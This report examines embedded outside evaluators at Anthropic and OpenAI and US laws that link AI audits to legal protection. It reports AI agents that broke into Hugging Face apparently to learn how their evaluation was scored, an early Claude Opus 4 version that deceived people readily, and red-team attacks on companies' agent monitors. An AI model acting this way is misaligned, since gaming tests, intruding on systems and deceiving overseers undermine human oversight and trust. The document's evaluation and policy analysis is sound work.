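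More time would not have solved every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, long before any pre-release test. Safety also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to sell or supply this kind of deeper evaluation, but the argument is sound.

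### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

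METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, a nonprofit, comes fairly close to this standard. Its updates page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations.

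Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a harsh report on a leading developer could reduce that income. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

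### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei with a similar promise on September 12. Two months later, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the program looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

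The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
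| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow redactions | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by staff | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who come in and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The published terms do not mention who could end the pilot early.

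The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious. Transluce will study at least one such model, and if it finds a problem, OpenAI's executives and the committee will know but the public will not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to evaluate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. One rule, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction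 merely because a finding is unfavorable.

On December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire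 reportedly declined.

OpenAI presents the four agreements as its way of meeting the accord between the White House and six AI companies. It does not mention Altman's pledge, which is much harder to satisfy. Anthropic, which had signed the accord by mid-October, describes it as a promise to partner with outside "auditors or evaluators". The only deadline is for hiring one, so a company could comply by signing a contract on December 31.

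### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments for a year before its staff began working inside the company. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claims that the models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong.

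On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access METR's resident team now has, and under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

The evaluators' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

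This kind of agreement doesn't last. If a company argues that its models are safe because they can't do much, each more capable model weakens that argument, and Anthropic releases several a year. An argument based on good safeguards would hold up better.

The reviewers also doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which greatly reduces the value of their agreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk from a company's models is high, and reviewers correctly identify a low risk 95% of the time. If they mistake a high risk for a low one 80% of the time, a favorable review reduces the chance that the risk is high only to about 17%. If they make that mistake 20% of the time, a favorable review reduces it to 5%.

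Anthropic did not use its veto or ask for redactions. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, though this review shows little sign of that. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any specific change to its monitoring or models in response to the review. It announced METR's deeper access five days before the review came out, but it had promised that access in September.

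### The estimate just under two

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic shared the private version of its report and a large amount of other internal data. With this deeper access, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

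Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known how close its estimate of AI's effect on its research speed was to a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

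A simple calculation supports METR. If the true figure followed a bell curve centered on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would have a 46% chance of being above 2. The chance would be somewhat lower because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but "not yet" still conveys much more confidence than the private numbers justified.

The public still can't check METR's work. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic why so much of METR's related report on AI research at the company was blacked out. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move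 faster. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.

Both of her reasons are credible, and the second is about safety as well as profit. But accepting them means the public has to rely on METR's judgment and on its right to disclose when a redaction affects its conclusions.

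METR's earlier reviews had also mostly changed what Anthropic wrote. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The claim relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had a similar exchange with Anthropic over a report on sabotage by AI models, assessing versions from February 11 and March 3.

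Better reports have some value because a company that has to defend its reasoning to METR may notice weaknesses in it, and regulators can only act on figures they have seen. But correcting a survey makes a model safer only if someone makes a different decision because of it. None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. California is suing over that attack. On July 28, METR set out which questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, what access investigators would need and how they should share the results. In August, it published its own findings on the break-in as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

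METR's most useful contribution was probably its explanation of why the agents did it. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have responded by securing the answers better. But agents that want to know how they will be graded may look for that information anywhere, and training that rewards high scores could be encouraging them. The explanation is tentative because METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did.

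The investigation could not prevent the break-in, but it produced a public account that did not come from OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, cited the incident in written testimony to the US Senate in September.

METR's effect on OpenAI is much harder to isolate. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. That is a bigger change in conduct than any review of a risk report has produced. But OpenAI had just suffered a public disaster and lawmakers were asking questions, so it would have had strong reasons to slow down even without METR's investigation. OpenAI's new pilots concentrate on training and internal use, where Apollo says the trouble began. This suggests that the incident changed what OpenAI lets outsiders examine.

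### Faults that companies fixed

The clearest evidence that evaluators reduce danger comes from narrow security tests. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought existing protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The Center's testers then combined the flaws with another technique and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

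This case is valuable because we know roughly what would have happened without the testers' persistence. OpenAI had looked at the flaws and dismissed them, so it would probably have left them alone, at least for a while.

Britain's AI Security Institute did similar work that year on safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic has said it restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. These accounts come mostly from the companies and the institutes, so they show that testing can lead to fixes but not how often it does.

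METR has also found weaknesses in the companies' internal defenses. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Such small teams found new faults in three weeks, which suggests that the companies had not looked very hard or that insiders tend to overlook such faults.

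Apollo's 2025 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known case in which evaluators advised against a release, but it is weaker evidence of outside influence than it seems. Apollo recommended against deploying that version, even inside the company, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic later released a different version, but according to the system card, Apollo's findings largely matched what Anthropic's own staff had already seen, and Anthropic believed it had mostly corrected the problem. Anthropic would therefore probably have fixed the model without Apollo, though the public might never have learned how the early version behaved.

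One case gives a rough idea of how much outside advice a company accepts. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI asked METR and other experts to review how it had estimated the danger of someone retraining them for harmful purposes. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent but only two of the other ten. Many of the changes were new analyses or clearer explanations. METR later published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can judge the refusals.

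### Measuring what an evaluator adds

Companies could make it easier to estimate what would have happened without outside evaluators by having their staff and the evaluators test the same model separately, then comparing the results. For example, if the staff found 30 faults and the evaluators found 20, with 12 on both lists, the evaluators found eight that the staff missed.

The overlap also provides an estimate of how many faults both teams missed, using the same method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The staff found 12 of the 20 faults the evaluators found, or 60%. If the staff also found 60% of all faults, the 30 they found imply a total of about 50. The two teams found 38 between them, so about 12 remain.

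The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults, which seems likely when they use similar tests. It also counts trivial and dangerous faults equally. But the comparison would cost very little and would be better evidence than a list of faults the company fixed. The comparison would only work if the company didn't show the evaluators its own results first.

### Checked or advised?

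A company that can withdraw an evaluator's access has some control over the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors.

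The criticism of Amodei's banking comparison is right. The law requires banks to admit examiners, and regulators can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there.

But METR's reports don't read like the work of a captured evaluator. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still gave it more access in October. METR then used that access to suggest that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. Anthropic may tolerate such criticism because ending the arrangement would be embarrassing. If so, METR can be critical as long as a bad report would hurt Anthropic less than publicly ending the arrangement. That protection is weakest for the most serious findings, because a report damaging enough to threaten a major release might well hurt Anthropic more than the embarrassment would.

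The right to publish therefore matters more than an evaluator's job title or a desk at the company. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is an adviser. If OpenAI follows its advice, that may prevent more harm than a critical public report would, but outsiders will have trouble finding out whether OpenAI did. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish over the company's objections, which makes it a partial check. None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

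Cotra raises a problem that better contracts would not solve. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to check. She therefore considers it premature to talk of "auditing" and thinks companies should first publish more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it. Embedded evaluators can work against this if a company treats them as a substitute for publication. Anthropic describes its program partly as a way to have outsiders assess information it can't release, and the British MPs have now seen how that works in practice.

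Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not agreed on the details. OpenAI will have read Transluce's first report by then, so the follow-up will be an early test of whether an evaluator can be critical and keep its access.

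## What legal protection do recent AI laws and bills give audited developers?

METR and other evaluators depend on agreements that AI companies can decline to renew. Legislatures can give audits a firmer basis by requiring them or by rewarding developers that volunteer for them. Since 2025, American lawmakers have proposed rewards ranging from near-immunity for certified products to a defense against state fines. But no American law yet appears to let a developer avoid compensating an injured person by passing an AI audit.

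### How California's shield shrank

California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI products. If a product injured someone or damaged property while certified, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". This defense would have defeated the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

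The shield protected anyone who used a certified product as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

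The bill would give legal force to certificates that its sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to issue. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. The presumption did not protect businesses that only used the product. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the judge found to contradict it, such as expert testimony that the developer had skipped a standard safety test.

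The presumption was gone by January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no defense or presumption in that month's version, and the later official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) don't list one either. In July, lawmakers agreed to add a much milder clause, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The clause was still in the bill when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

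The clause gives a developer little new protection, since juries can usually consider an audit anyway. But it makes it relevant that an audit took place, whatever the auditor concluded. The law also defines an AI audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a developer could cite an audit in which nobody tested the product.

The final law keeps audits voluntary. It directs a state agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The audited company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

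Companies may still feel pressure to buy audits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Workday and the accounting firm EY, warned that the clause on lawsuits would lead companies to get audits "defensively". It wanted lawmakers to specify that going without an audit can't by itself prove fault. The final law only partly does this. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but a plaintiff could still argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. The group also objected that nobody had settled how the state would identify the standards that count in court. Until the state identifies them, the clause may have no effect.

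Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state must set up the registry by January 1, 2029, CalMatters reports. The registry should help customers find auditors and help the state discipline bad ones, but California still doesn't generally require AI developers to hire an auditor.

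### Two Illinois bills

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability without requiring an audit. It would have applied when a developer's model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. To qualify, the developer had to have published safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

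Taken literally, the threshold could have let a developer owe less for injuring more people. A developer that carelessly injured 99 people with average losses of $1 million each could have owed $99 million, but it would have owed nothing if it had injured 100. The exception for recklessness could also have discouraged safety research. A company is usually reckless only if it consciously ignores a serious danger, so a developer that found a danger and responded badly might have lost protection it could have kept by never looking.

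OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, arguing that the bill focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid rules that differ from state to state. Anthropic opposed it, objecting that a transparency law should not free developers from liability. The bill did not become law.

By the end of May, both companies were publicly supporting SB 315, which requires audits but gives audited developers no legal protection. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, despite what Skadden describes as the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Illinois law is similar to those in California and New York, but it is the only one that requires an outside audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI now presents the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls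 "reverse federalism".

In about two months, OpenAI had gone from backing legal protection that didn't require an audit to backing an audit requirement that offered no such protection. It may have changed its mind about audits, or decided that SB 3444 would not pass and that similar rules in three large states were the best it could get.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements where needed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw.

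Auditors don't need a license, but they must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. The developer initially judges whether they qualify. Few firms can have much of this experience yet. Skadden suggests that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors some practice.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, making misleading statements about safety and not following the developer's own safety framework. Rejecting an auditor's recommendation is not a separate violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue even for the smallest company the audit rule covers, so the fines alone may not deter much.

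Passing the audit gives the developer no special protection in court. The Act preserves existing rights to sue but creates no new right for injured people to sue over violations. The audit report is therefore ordinary evidence that either side can use. Illinois courts generally treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, not automatic proof of it, so a finding that the developer broke the Act might not decide the case.

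### Can Illinois read the full report?

The California Assembly committee wrote that state officials would have access to audit reports under Illinois's SB 315, but did not mention redactions. DLA Piper concludes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. A developer must send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if either asks for access, it gets the report "with redactions". The confusion may come from a separate provision that exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps during an investigation, but did not require developers to submit them unprompted.

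A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and an auditor's most serious findings could easily involve all three. This weakens enforcement because the attorney general may need other grounds to suspect a violation before seeing the best evidence of it. But the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court could still order it to produce the report after an accident.

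### Federal bills protect different people

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which has not become law. It would protect AI developers from most civil liability for errors that occur when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and keep it up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill does not require an outsider to check whether the documentation is accurate.

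Under the RISE Act, a doctor who gave a child the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice could still face a malpractice claim, but the child's parents generally could not recover damages from the developer. Doctors therefore have a reason to check the chatbot's answers, but the developer has less reason to fix errors, even though a single fix could protect the patients of every doctor who uses the product.

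The *Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. In July, Obernolte introduced a more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It reportedly gives the IVO a liability shield, but its audit provisions do not give the developer a matching defense.

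The July bill has two levels of scrutiny. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their safety measures were good enough. At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its planned response, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate.

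Officials could read the IVO's full report and challenge excessive redactions in the public version, which Illinois officials can't do under SB 315. Fines could also be much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day. But these fines would apply to refusing access or failing to submit a report, and the July text does not require developers to make every recommended fix. The government could restrict a model by emergency order only if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

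The standard for judging safety measures could also help a developer in court. Mitigation would be "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $10 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model would meet the standard without the safeguard, but a court applying Learned Hand's test would find the developer negligent for omitting it. A jury that heard only that an expert had found the risk acceptable could easily miss the difference.

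*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes a revised FRONTIER Act that would neither set binding federal safety standards nor override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4.

### Credit for following a framework

Texas offers more limited protection that doesn't depend on hiring an auditor. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

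Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, included a similar defense. To use it, a company had to find and fix the violation and otherwise follow a recognized framework. Lawmakers later postponed the Act, so no company could have used the defense before June 30, 2026.

These defenses are closer to the older compliance credit for companies that police themselves than to SB 813's original shield. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and the same was true of Colorado's, so a company that uses the defense avoids a penalty without depriving anyone of compensation. An outside auditor may help a company find a violation, but a certificate alone doesn't qualify it for the defense.

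Other states are still considering IVOs. The trade group TechNet told California lawmakers that Ohio's HB 628 proposed a similar system and that Connecticut's SB 5 included a pilot program. It warned that developers could face incompatible ideas of best practice. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs are feasible, according to DLA Piper.

The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Duty | Who picks and pays the auditor | Publication | Legal effect | Status |
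|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, early 2025 | None; certification voluntary | Developer, from certifiers the state designates | Certifier's yearly report to the state | Defense to most injury claims over certified products | Amended away |
| California SB 813, final | None; audit voluntary | Developer | IVO reports to the state on its methods | Audit counts as relevant evidence | Signed September 2026 |
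| Illinois SB 3444 | Safety reports | No audit | Developer's own reports | No liability for mass harm unless intentional or reckless | Did not pass |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Summary and redacted report | No shield | Signed July 2026 |
| RISE Act | Technical documentation | No audit | Developer's documentation | Immunity for most errors in professional use | Introduced June 2025 |
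| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yearly audit; IVO for the largest developers | Developer; IVO needs a federal license | Summary and redacted report | Near-immunity for the IVO over catastrophes | Revised; not law |
| Texas AI law | Avoid banned uses | No audit | None required for the defense | Defense to state penalties | In force |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | No audit | None required for the defense | Defense to state penalties | Postponed to June 2026 |

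### The case for trading protection for audits

Supporters of legal protection can point out that legislatures often fail to require audits. Early versions of California's 2025 laws on frontier models and companion chatbots both required them, but lawmakers removed the requirement from each before passing it. A developer whose lobbyists would defeat an audit mandate might still agree to audits voluntarily if it got enough legal protection in return.

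Legal protection could also persuade companies to seek audits even when no mandate covers them. The Illinois audit rule covers only a few very large companies. It wouldn't apply to a medical chatbot company with $20 million in revenue, but that company could have sought a certificate under the original SB 813.

Fathom argued that expert organizations could update their standards as AI changed, and compared these organizations to the private body that writes American accounting rules. A group of academics and civil-society experts made a similar case to the Senate committee, arguing that AI was developing too unpredictably for traditional agencies to regulate well and that developers needed legal clarity as well as guardrails.

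The strongest argument for this protection is that a certifier could demand more care than a court would. A jury may not know how long a careful developer should test a model for deception, so a developer can skimp on the test and still avoid a finding of negligence. The original SB 813 required certified developers to exercise "heightened care". If certifiers had enforced that strictly, the public might have gained more from safer products than injured people would have lost in court.

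The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that a legal shield is unnecessary if the standards are good. A company that meets them can already tell the court so, and the court can treat them as the measure of reasonable care. If the standards are bad, they argued, victims should be free to prove it. Supporters could answer that a developer has to pay for the audit now, while the benefit in court is uncertain and may be years away. That is a fair reason to give audits some legal weight, but not to make a certificate decisive.

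The industry's positions also cast doubt on the need for a shield, since at least some of the largest developers seem willing to accept audits without one. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it offered near-immunity, complaining of vague terms and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois with no shield. But a company risks little by supporting a popular bill, and these examples don't show what smaller developers would do.

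### What injured people would give up

The Senate committee's staff worried most about what would happen after certification. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers beyond what the certifier required. A business using the product might avoid examining it closely, because evidence that it knew about a danger could help a victim argue that the harm was intentional. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as the New York garages seem to have done with emissions tests.

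A coalition including TechEquity and the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of a certified AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability unless it had intended the crash. It would escape even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate, because the defense depended on whether the certificate was valid when the plane went down.

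Under the bill, a certifier had to withdraw certificates from products that no longer met its requirements, and the attorney general could remove a certifier if a product it had approved caused significant harm. The threat of losing its business might have made a certifier stricter. But the attorney general would usually have learned of a bad certificate only after someone was hurt, and the victims would still have had no claim against the developer.

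The coalition wanted lawmakers simply to regulate AI developers like the makers of other dangerous products. Illinois has since shown that a state can require audits without taking away injured people's legal claims. Supporters of giving developers legal protection in exchange for audits can still object that an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer follows its own framework, which may require no more than ordinary care.

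The disagreement depends largely on how often careless developers would pass an audit. In the earlier example, complete immunity made carelessness cheaper than taking care once about 59% of careless developers passed. Nobody has comparable figures for AI certifiers, and California would have granted its legal shield before any certifier had a track record. Requiring audits first would let a legislature see how auditors perform before deciding whether their approval should bring legal protection.

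### Protecting the auditor instead

The FRONTIER Act's July text could leave victims without a claim against an auditor who missed an obvious danger. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The IVO would also get a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case before the victim could demand its documents.

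A good reason for some protection is that liability could drive auditors out of the market. Suppose an IVO charges $5 million and faces a 0.5% chance of having to pay $1 billion after a catastrophe. Its expected liability would equal its entire fee, leaving nothing to pay staff. A small nonprofit might refuse the work or be unable to get insurance, which could leave the market to auditors with the least to lose.

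The bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses, though it may also lead them to list every conceivable one to protect themselves.

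Losing a license doesn't compensate victims. Women with PIP breast implants sued the manufacturer's certifier because PIP had gone bankrupt and could no longer pay. Even a large AI developer might likewise be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Capping the IVO's liability and requiring insurance to cover it would give victims a source of compensation and still let the IVO price its risk. If Congress instead passed the July bill's immunity and a state also adopted a shield for developers, victims could have nobody to sue.

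## Which audit designs are hardest to reduce to box-ticking?

A legal shield does the most damage when careless developers can easily pass the audit that earns it, which depends on how lawmakers design the audit. Raji and colleagues warn that if a company picks and pays its auditor, controls what the auditor sees and has to do little afterward, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning a company's check of itself.

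Rules against box-ticking work mostly in combination, because companies can find a way around each one. A company that can't choose its auditor can still withhold records. Full access to records doesn't prevent an auditor from ignoring the worst ones to keep a client.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the auditor can no longer win extra work by being lenient. The best evidence is the Gujarat trial, though it changed how auditors were selected, how they were paid and how their work was back-checked at the same time.

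AI companies have begun to accept part of this argument. When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In a pooled system, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of money. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence about which works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

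Cost is not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing all six companies in the White House agreement would cost $30 million a year, a small sum for a group that includes Google and Nvidia.

But pooling the money achieves little if the developer still chooses which auditor gets it, because auditors will still compete to please the developer. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate reports, though only about losses they cover. An insurer whose payout is capped at $100 million loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

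Auditors can also have personal and business ties to a developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. The letter's conditions would bar a frontier company from owning or governing its evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or paying it more for certain findings. Accenture may not meet the condition on other business, because it and Anthropic set up a joint group in 2025 to help companies adopt Claude.

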